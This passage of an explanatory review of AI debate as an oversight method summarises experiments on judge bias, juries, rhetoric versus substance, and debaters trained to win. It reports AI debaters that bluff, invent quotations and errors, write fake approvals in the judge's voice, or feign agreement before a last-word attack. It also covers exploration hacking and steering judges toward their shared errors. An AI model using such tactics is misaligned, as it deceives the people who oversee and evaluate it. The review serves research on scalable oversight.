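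Some of the smaller models favored the argument that came first on the page, even without an assigned belief. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%, and this order effect was strong enough that its overall accuracy fell from 72% before the debate to 48% after it.

### Stronger opinions

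Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold firmer views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judges could question them.

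| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainstream** | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| **Sceptical** | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics is not significant (p = 0.2). The paper's abstract calls these differences improvements, but about half of the difference for mainstream judges arose because consultancy made them less accurate. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

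The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change to the study of human judges and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

The evidence here that debate can correct a mistaken outlook is weaker than it seems. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views did little to predict whether they would get a specific claim wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people with the mistaken general belief began at 20% accuracy.

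People's confidence in their first answer is more informative. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with confidence below 40 out of 100, but only 33% of those above 70. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more, by 4 to 5 points, though that difference was not significant.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debaters gain from knowing what the judge believes. They gave GPT-4o judges the beliefs and backgrounds of the human participants. These judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about them and 78.5% when the debaters had a full description. Both sides received the description, so any advantage from tailoring arguments to the judge may have cancelled out.

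A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and they spent about 20 minutes per question checking its answers online. They grew more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, often because they had found nothing that contradicted it. They answered 73–74% of the questions correctly, and would have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4.

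The same bias could affect debates, although the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not include any. In a proposer-and-critic debate, the judge always knows which answer the model gave first. A judge who expects that answer to be right may treat a weak reply to the critic as good enough.

### Errors that debaters can find

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists several other sources of systematic error in human judges, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Systematic errors do more damage in a debate than equally rare random ones.

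Suppose a judge gets 1% of simple questions wrong at random. Asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.03%, and no debater can know in advance which reading will go wrong. Now suppose the judge always gets the same 1% of questions wrong. Asking again doesn't help. A debater with a false claim only has to steer the debate to one of these questions, and if she can choose among k possible endings, the chance that at least one of them will fool the judge is

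1 − 0.99ᵏ

A judge who is 99% accurate on randomly chosen questions can still be misled by a debater who can steer the debate towards an ending the judge gets wrong. If the judge's errors occur at random, the chance that at least one such ending exists is 63% among 100 possible endings and over 99% among 500. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) warns that capable debaters could exploit human judges in this way.

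A 2025 proposal would make the protocol tolerate a limited number of such errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, may mark up to a share ε of all questions as ones on which he thinks people can't be trusted. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob answers it instead of the judge.

In an earlier example, Alice falsely claimed that there are 32 primes below 128, and won by steering the debate to 91, which the judge wrongly believed to be prime. If ε is 1%, Bob can mark one of the 128 numbers. He marks 91, answers that it isn't prime, and wins.

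Bob can also use the rule dishonestly. If Alice had correctly claimed 31 primes, he could have marked 97, which is prime, and answered that it isn't. She could still defend the claim that there are at least 25 primes, since changing one answer leaves her with 30. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when she has an argument that would survive errors on any share ε of the questions. The rule therefore protects the judge against false claims but makes some true ones impossible to defend, much as the stability requirement does in prover-estimator debate.

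Bob can't write out a mark for every possible question. Instead, the proposal is to save a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and ask it about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time. The judge can check a random sample of questions to see whether the copy rejects too many. But the copy would have to foresee where the debate might go, which could be very hard.

It is also unclear which questions the share ε refers to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. Bob also knows Alice's claim when he chooses his marks, so he can use them all on the few judgements that matter to it. One practical suggestion is to raise ε until the system being trained stops making useful progress, and then lower it slightly.

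### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury changes the decision rule, so that the verdict depends on several judges' votes instead of one. If the jurors make their errors independently, the majority is right with these probabilities:

| Each juror's chance of being right | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 7 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| **40%** | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

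The first row illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for juries. In the second row, a shared bias makes each juror more likely to be wrong than right on a particular question, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Jurors who are usually right can still face such a question if a debater steers the debate towards it.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but voted separately. A simple vote counted each judge equally, while a weighted vote counted each in proportion to their confidence, so one judge at 98 could outvote two others at 55 and 40.

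Weighted votes were right in 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% after it (p = .028), the highest final accuracy of any format with human judges. The accuracy of simple votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this improvement comes from the debate rather than the voting rule, because each comparison uses the same rule before and after. On the same verdicts, weighting produced two more correct groups than simple voting, both before the debate (33 versus 31) and after it (47 versus 45).

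Voting itself may have raised accuracy by a few percentage points. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% for simple votes. But with only 72 groups, the match could be a coincidence.

In a separate condition, jurors discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

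### Why panels of similar models gained little

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of model panels. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple votes and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted ones, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. These averages are near 50% because the researchers gave half the panels a majority with the mistaken belief. Simple votes after the debate mostly reproduced the majority's initial belief. They were right in 95% of the three-judge panels that started with a correct majority and in 12% of those that started with a mistaken one.

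Confidence was also a poor guide to which models to trust. Claude's confidence depended mainly on whether an answer fitted its assigned belief, which added 10 points, while correctness added only 3.5. Weighting votes like these by confidence can give a shared bias more influence. People's confidence was more informative. Their verdicts were right 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75, compared with 61% overall.

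Discussion made some panels of judges less accurate and others more accurate. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven-judge panels that mixed several models discussed the debate without having to agree. These judges were also given different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds helped.

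Model juries also share errors when nobody assigns them a belief. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how closely jurors' errors go together when models compare written answers, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

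n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven jurors with ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to 7 / 6.7, or about 1.04, independent jurors, so the six beyond the first add almost nothing. Juries of MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, so seven jurors were equivalent to roughly 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

Two other 2026 studies also found little or no clear gain in accuracy from grading with several models instead of one. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single model, and needed three times as many model runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury was clearly more accurate than its best member. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of the 83 questions that a separate grading model had confidently got wrong. Some of these apparent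 errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, but adding more models of this kind would not have caught any real ones.

The judges in *SLMJury* also debated one another, but no debating group was more accurate than its strongest member alone. None of these grading studies had a jury judge a debate between two opposing sides. In the debates Carro and colleagues ran, both sides argued for assigned statements and had no information about the jurors' beliefs, so even there no debater was looking for errors the jurors shared. Mixed panels of models might do less well against a debater that looked for such errors.

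## Substance and style in the arguments

A debater can persuade a judge with a better argument or with one that only sounds better. We can find out how much each matters by holding the rules and the judge fixed and changing only what the debaters say.

The substance of an argument is the part that bears on which answer is right, such as evidence, valid inferences, and errors found in the other side's case. Its style is what a writer could change without changing the substance, such as length, jargon, framing and confidence. In the rectangle debate, Alice's arithmetic about the negative factors was substance. If she had instead written that "any competent mathematician excludes such degenerate configurations", she would have reached the same conclusion with jargon and confidence, and the judge would have had nothing to check.

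A rough test for telling substance from style is whether the side with the wrong answer could have used the same feature just as easily. Anyone can sound confident, but Bob can't produce a correct calculation that yields a third rectangle, because there is no third rectangle.

The number of claims a debater makes is hard to classify as substance or style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in written conversations. The number of fact-checkable claims seemed to account for much of AI's advantage, and limiting how much the AI could deliver reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. Each claim is content, but a judge who simply counts claims is responding to style, because the count doesn't show how strongly the claims support a side. Suppose Alice makes twelve independent claims, and each raises the odds that she is right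 by a factor of 1.1. Together they raise the odds by 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1, which should impress a judge. But if all twelve come from one unreliable witness, they are worth little more than a single claim. They are also worth little if Bob could have found twelve equally good claims for his side but had no room for them.

Researchers tried to separate content from style in human debates before language models could debate well. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) analysed 118 public debates in which the winner was the side that gained more of the audience's votes. A program that used only linguistic features, such as pronouns, hedges and questions, predicted the winner 66.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.7%, about nine more debates, when the program also estimated how strong each topic was for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the topic of executing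 innocent people helps the abolitionists however they phrase it.

However, the program relied partly on who won to learn which topics were strong, so "strong" here means persuasive rather than true. The motions were also policy questions with no agreed answer. Researchers needed questions with known answers to find out whether better arguments lead judges to the truth.

### When better debating helped

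Khan and colleagues improved AI debaters' arguments without changing the rules. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N versions of an argument (16 in the main tests) and a selector keeps the most persuasive one. The selector was a language model that, like the judge, had not read the story under debate, and nobody told it which answer was correct. Every debate had three rounds and the same word limit, which the researchers set because judges had favoured longer arguments.

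Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With the selected arguments, they scored as follows:

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In consultancy, the same kind of selection made the model judge less accurate, because it helped consultants more when defending the wrong answer. More persuasive arguments therefore improved or reduced the judge's accuracy depending on whether the rules provided an opponent.

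The selection could have worked by favoring better evidence or prose that the judge liked. Most of the results suggest it favored evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations from the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge did better when debaters could present only quotations than when they could also argue in their own words. It did worst with arguments and no quotations, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. When human judges reached the wrong verdict, the correct side had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of cases and had failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%.

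Some evidence also suggests that the selection catered to the judge's tastes. The gains were smaller when the selector was a different model from the judge. If the selector had only been picking out good evidence, the choice of model should have mattered less. But the replacement model had a strong bias towards one position on the page, so it may just have been a poor selector.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, trained the debater instead of selecting among its arguments. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, whether or not that side was right. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had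 trained on earlier human verdicts.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the untrained one (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in a similar way made them more convincing but did not make judges more accurate.

Training also affected debaters' and consultants' use of quotes differently. Debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants came to quote 70% fewer, although the consultants' trend was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first.

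Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Across successive versions of the debater, win rates under GPT-4o and under the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. The debater had evidently learned more than the quirks of one judge. But both judges came from the same developer and may favor the same kinds of prose, so the result doesn't prove that the debater won on substance.

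The researchers also measured what each part of a debate contributes. A judge who heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. Judging the case for each answer separately and averaging the results gave 72%. Showing the judge both cases at once gave 75%, and a debate in which each side could reply to the other gave 77%. Most of the 9-point gain came from hearing and comparing both sides. The replies can account for at most the last 2 points, and those may come from the different training that debaters received.

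The judge could not read the story in either experiment, so a good quotation was new information, and a debater could become more persuasive just by finding a better one. Khan and colleagues expected that without a tool to verify quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right. These experiments, like the others with hidden texts, are weaker evidence about a judge who already has all the facts, because a speech that persuades such a judge more may contain nothing new.

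### The detective debates

In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues tried to make speeches more persuasive without strengthening the case behind them.

In one of the four mysteries, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave marks in the bedroom carpet, but suspicion also falls on Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets. One AI debater accused Fiona and the other the colonel. Each recounted the facts, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The instructions allowed the debaters to interpret the facts as they liked but not to invent any.

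For each of four stories, the researchers made one original debate and 16 rewritten ones (four techniques, applied to each of the two sides, in two versions), for a total of 68 debates. Each rewrite changed only one side's accusation and rebuttal, and left both sides' accounts of the facts the same. The 369 participants never saw the stories, and earned an extra $0.50 for naming the real culprit.

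The first speaker won 66.9% of the time when the researchers had rewritten its own speeches and 49.7% when they had rewritten its opponent's. The average shift towards the rewritten side is half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The interval reflects chance differences between judges but not between stories, and four stories are too few to show how much the effect varies from story to story.

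Participants were right about 51% of the time with both the original and the rewritten debates, as expected when both sides benefit equally often from rewriting. This is close to chance, so the original debates gave people little help in finding the culprit, which left plenty of room for rhetoric to sway them.

In the researchers' statistical model, rewriting a side's speeches multiplied its odds of winning by about 1.44, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. If the evidence against a side were so clear that it had only a 5% chance, the same rewriting would raise that to just 7%. This calculation assumes that rhetoric multiplies the odds equally in close and one-sided cases, which nobody has tested here. If the assumption is roughly right, rhetoric distorts verdicts most when the substance leaves the judge undecided.

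### How much of the shift was style?

The four techniques changed different things:

| Technique | What the rewriting changed | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring** | One reason came first, and the rebuttal returned to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| **Fallacies** | The inference from the facts to the conclusion | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| **Jargon** | Only the wording | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
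| **Length** | A further reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. About 75 people judged each kind of rewrite, so the interval for each technique is about twice as wide as the overall one. The estimates are also too close together to show that any technique works better than another (p = .956).

Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence verdicts even when the evidence in the story is unchanged. But the judges saw only the debate, and the lengthened speeches also contained an extra reason. One participant sided with a lengthened speech arguing against Colonel Barrow because his large pockets suggested a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet did for Fiona. The pockets come second in the researchers' list of reasons to suspect the colonel, so they may be the reason that the lengthening added.

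Fallacies are also a matter of substance, since a fallacious speech contains a worse inference. One of the researchers' examples treats a single outburst at a coworker as proof of what a defendant is capable of. A judge who accepts this has misjudged the argument itself, which is a serious weakness but a different one from being impressed by long words.

Only the jargon rewrites come close to changing style alone, and their estimated effect on people could easily be zero. The experiment shows that this mixture of rhetorical techniques shifts verdicts, but not how much of the shift comes from style.

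The researchers' choice of debates affects how widely the result applies. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and none the wrong way, which guaranteed an average shift of at least 17 points among those models. The published verdicts give a shift of 25 points (97 switches in 384 verdicts). In a story about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models named the thief in the original debate, but none did after one jargon rewrite of the speeches accusing an innocent wrestler. The other jargon rewrite for the same side changed only one model's verdict.

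The human participants played no part in this selection, so it can't have produced their 8.6-point shift by chance. But the figure applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and untested rhetoric might move people less. A debater that learns from verdicts would also keep whatever works, though, so the selected speeches may be the more relevant sample.

### Judges who resisted

After giving their verdicts, participants said which side, if either, had seemed biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged a rewritten debate. They were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), presumably because they distrusted the rewritten side even when it was right. People may also have called a side biased because they had already voted against it. Among people who read an original debate,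 49% also reported bias, compared with 55% of those who read a rewritten one.

Focusing on evidence did not protect people either, as 69% of those who mainly cited physical evidence sided with the rewritten speeches. The exception was 8 people who said they had looked for contradictions and inconsistencies. Only 2 of them sided with the rewritten speeches, compared with 119 of the other 188 people who explained their verdicts in rewritten debates.

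Eight people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and they all had the easiest story. All eight named the real culprit, so the two who sided with the rewritten speeches must have read debates in which the researchers had rewritten the correct side, and the other six must have read debates in which the researchers had rewritten the wrong side. The evidence of resistance is therefore six people who got an easy story right despite rhetoric on the other side. People who explained their verdicts on that story were typically right 72% of the time. At that rate, six people would all be right about 14% of the time without any special skill at spotting contradictions.

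Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide. This might help, but the experiment gives some reason for doubt. Before using a debate, the researchers had an AI judge score both sides on a six-part rubric that included logic, and both sides scored at least 27 out of 30 even in the debates with deliberate fallacies. A side could lose three points for logic and still pass, but such a checklist evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject a bad inference.

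### Showing that substance won

To show that Alice won by the substance of her argument, we need to know whether she would still have won with a worse argument that sounded just as good. It isn't enough to know that she was right or that the judge mentioned her evidence.

An experimenter could prepare four versions of her speech. Two contain the sound argument, and two have the same argument with its decisive fact removed. One of each pair is in plain words and the other in persuasive ones. Suppose she wins this often against the same opponent (the numbers are invented):

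| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound argument** | 70% | 76% |
| **Decisive fact removed** | 40% | 58% |

With plain wording, the decisive fact is worth 30 points, so it clearly affects the judge's verdict. With persuasive wording, it is worth only 18. Persuasive wording adds 6 points to the sound argument and 18 to the broken one, so it mainly narrows the gap between them. An experimenter who tested only sound arguments would see just the 6-point gain and might conclude that style hardly matters.

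None of these experiments fills in the whole table, because the jargon rewrites change only the wording of a case and the tests with and without quotations change only the evidence. Filling it in also requires the experimenter to know which fact is decisive. That is possible in a detective story, but not with an obfuscated argument, where even the debaters can't find the flaw.

Alice's opponent, Bob, should also be able to reply to each version, since he might point out that the decisive fact is missing. The experimenter should then repeat the test with Alice defending an answer that the judge doesn't already favour, because sharing the judge's beliefs may have helped the debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

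When the judge can't see the source text, the experimenter can also check the verdict by giving the same transcripts to a second judge who can. If Alice persuades the first judge but not the second, she probably won because the first judge couldn't see what she had left out.

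## What happens when debaters are trained to win

An untrained debater may rarely use a trick that fools the judge. Training a debater to win makes it use whatever wins more often, so a trick that once caused only rare mistakes can come to decide most verdicts.

Suppose 1% of Bob's critiques are bluffs, which win 60% of the time, while his other critiques win 40%. At first, bluffing adds only 0.2 percentage points to his win rate. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of critique in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of a bluff grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per round. After 20 rounds they are

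(1/99) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 34 to 1

About 97% of Bob's critiques are now bluffs, and his win rate is 59%. The judge and the rules haven't changed, but the judge's weakness for bluffs now gains Bob 19 points instead of 0.2. Training changes D, the way debaters respond to the rules, but not J, the judge's response to a transcript.

Tricks may also carry over to new questions more easily than skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their data, a model that learned from true answers fell well behind on problems it hadn't trained on, while a model that learned to satisfy a judge fell behind much less. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

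### Training without an opponent

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows that when nobody argues the other side, a judge can pass more answers even though no more of them are correct. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

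Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same data and training method, raised accuracy by about 3 points and did not make the judge more generous. The earlier reward therefore caused the inflation, not training in general. A Llama model that judged itself was harder to exploit, probably because it was stricter before training, when it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen.

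### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. In the earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the researchers assigned the answers, so training could only change how well the debaters argued for them. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice chooses her own answer, so training can also make the answer itself better or worse.

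The main version follows the rules of the rectangle debate, but without Alice's second turn. Alice writes a solution and Bob critiques it. The weaker judge, which is not trained, then votes eight times. Alice's reward r is again her share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − r.

To find out which speeches to encourage, the researchers picked one turn at random, kept everything before it, and had the model write that turn several times. For example, Bob might write four critiques of the same solution that win 1, 2, 2 and 5 votes respectively, out of a possible eight. His rewards would be 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.625, and training would make critiques like the fourth more likely, whether the fourth had found a real error or invented one. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

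The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. In the other, a program rewarded Alice if her final answer matched the true one. The results of this second kind give a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's rewards could achieve.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began writing comments as if she were Bob and the judge, and 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated her reasoning.

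One of these solutions concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. She wrote approving remarks in the names of Bob and the judge, including "Easy win", and the judge voted for her. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type some older letters before it arrives. A real opponent could have refuted her with one example, such as letter 7 followed by letter 9.

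### The word limit

Adding an opponent did not work at first. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the judge favoured long arguments, so Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed. We would expect this, because if Bob nearly always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn Alice about 0 and she has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Bob could still reason privately at any length. The judge now remained reliable for much longer than it did without a critic, as measured by the Matthews coefficient, and Alice kept most of what she had learned. The table shows her peak accuracy on problems she had not trained on:

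| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, no critic** | 72.63% | 71.74% | 3 |
| **Judge, with critic** | 74.74% | 73.69% | 4 |
| **True answers** | 77.30% | 75.85% | 1 |

Training on true answers beat training with the judge alone by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. Debate gained 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 of these, so it closed

2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

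of the gap. This percentage is less certain than the ranking. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, it would have closed only 23% of the gap. If instead the peak for true answers were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have closed 66%. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

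After accuracy peaked, it stayed near that level with a critic but fell without one. This difference matters more than the 2-point gain because developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy is highest, so they can't stop training then.

Part of this advantage could come from slower training. To keep the two-player version stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. With slower training, Alice would take longer to learn to fool the judge and might reach a higher peak before then. Training Alice alone at the same slow pace would show how much of the difference comes from Bob.

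In the published debates, Bob is sometimes useful. In one, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a sum could take a value it can't reach. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against her. In another, Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself about a special case. The judge worked through her algebra and rejected the objection.

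He also learned less admirable habits. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He complained that wording was ambiguous, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won him a few votes but seldom a majority. When he had 150 words, he used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held up.

The word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from exposing a flaw in Alice's solution. A subtle error might take 300 words to explain to a weak judge, and a critic with only 100 may lose a case it should win. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback.

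### The critic's advantage

Bob has an advantage even with short critiques. He sees Alice's solution before he chooses his attack, while she has to write a solution that can withstand any attack. In the main version, he also has the last word.

Kenton and colleagues think this is partly desirable, because it forces Alice to make her first solution overwhelmingly convincing. But that helps only if correct solutions are easier to defend than incorrect ones, and they aren't if capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws work equally well against both.

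To see whether an extra turn would help, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve few problems on its own and had to rely more on the debaters. Without a critic, Alice quickly learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting Alice rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone.

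The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge. This fits the finding that replies added little to verdicts in debates between untrained debaters, although Elasky and colleagues explicitly left open whether replies would be useful in training.

The rebuttal helped, which is surprising given what the debaters wrote. With the weakened judge, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. She replied with bold text, capital letters and accusations against him. The extra turn doesn't seem to have made them more honest, but it does seem to have made the judge more careful. The judge focused more on mathematical details when it had read both sides.

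### A critic that agreed and then attacked

In 2026, another team trained debaters on competition mathematics and found worse judge hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter format, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. The longer format added a rebuttal and a final response from the critic.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer format, it often first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge.

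The researchers blame two rules. One rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution, so the critic got no reward for honestly agreeing. The other gave the critic the last word. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an attack is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or just lead the critic to find another trick.

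The proposer's solutions became more accurate all the same. With the Llama judge, both debate formats led to better solutions than training with no critic, though not as good as training on true answers. A judge can be wrong most of the time and still give useful rewards, as long as right solutions do better than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 80% of the correct ones and 95% of the rest. The judge is then right only

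0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 42.5%

of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a correct solution wins 20% of the time and an incorrect one 5%, so the proposer still does better by being correct. That incentive would disappear if the critic won every debate, as Bob almost did without a word limit.

These results call for caution because the published curves show only one training run for each format, and the team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the other team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit.

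Both teams rewarded the critic for rejection and, in their simpler formats, gave it the last word, but the DeepMind judge held up much better. DeepMind's tighter word limit may explain this, since the other team's limit of 768 tokens is several times the length of the longest critique DeepMind allowed. However, the models and problems also differed.

### Starting conditions and training dynamics

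The paper on the Qwen experiment distinguishes choices that set where training starts from choices that determine where it leads. The debaters' prompts and the initial model are starting conditions, while the order of turns, what each debater can see and what the judge rewards affect every step of training. The paper predicts that the influence of prompts will fade as training continues and that the influence of these rules will last.

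The DeepMind experiments mostly support this. One prompt told Bob that he was an "Honest Broker" who must confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Both versions of Bob learned to attack and nitpick in the same way, because both received the same reward, 1 − r.

Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training she gave wrong answers, but she sometimes failed to hide the mistake and wrote in her solution that she was supposed to be wrong. Her accuracy then rose to about the same peak as with normal instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer.

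Training did not always remove the effect of the prompts. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him. Training discourages a debater from following an instruction only if doing so lowers its reward, and following the instruction to lie often raised Bob's. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with the normal Bob.

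Training may not find the best strategies even when the rewards are well designed. In Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiment, discussed earlier, neither of the small models learned to play well. UK AISI is particularly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One test UK AISI suggests is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could.

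In a related comparison, Kenton and colleagues had debaters from slightly different stages of training debate each other. Later versions of Bob beat earlier ones for roughly the first 25% of training, and Alice kept improving until about 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

Bob was still capable of improving, however. In a separate test, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that alone, but improved slowly when rewarded only for convincing the judge of the truth. So the judge was part of what held him back. Its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too hard to change.

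### Adding a critic or improving the critique

Arcadia Alignment provides the most direct comparison between the effect of a rule and the effect of better arguments. Its best-of-N study, described earlier, uses the speeches that the judge scores highest in place of a trained debater's. The researchers could therefore add an ordinary critique first, then test whether a more effective one made any further difference.

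An invented example shows how this works. The judge gives one right and one wrong solution these chances of being correct:

| | Right solution | Wrong solution | Proposer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | 0.70 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| **Ordinary critique** | 0.60 | 0.30 | Right |
| **Most damaging critique** | 0.45 | 0.10 | Right |

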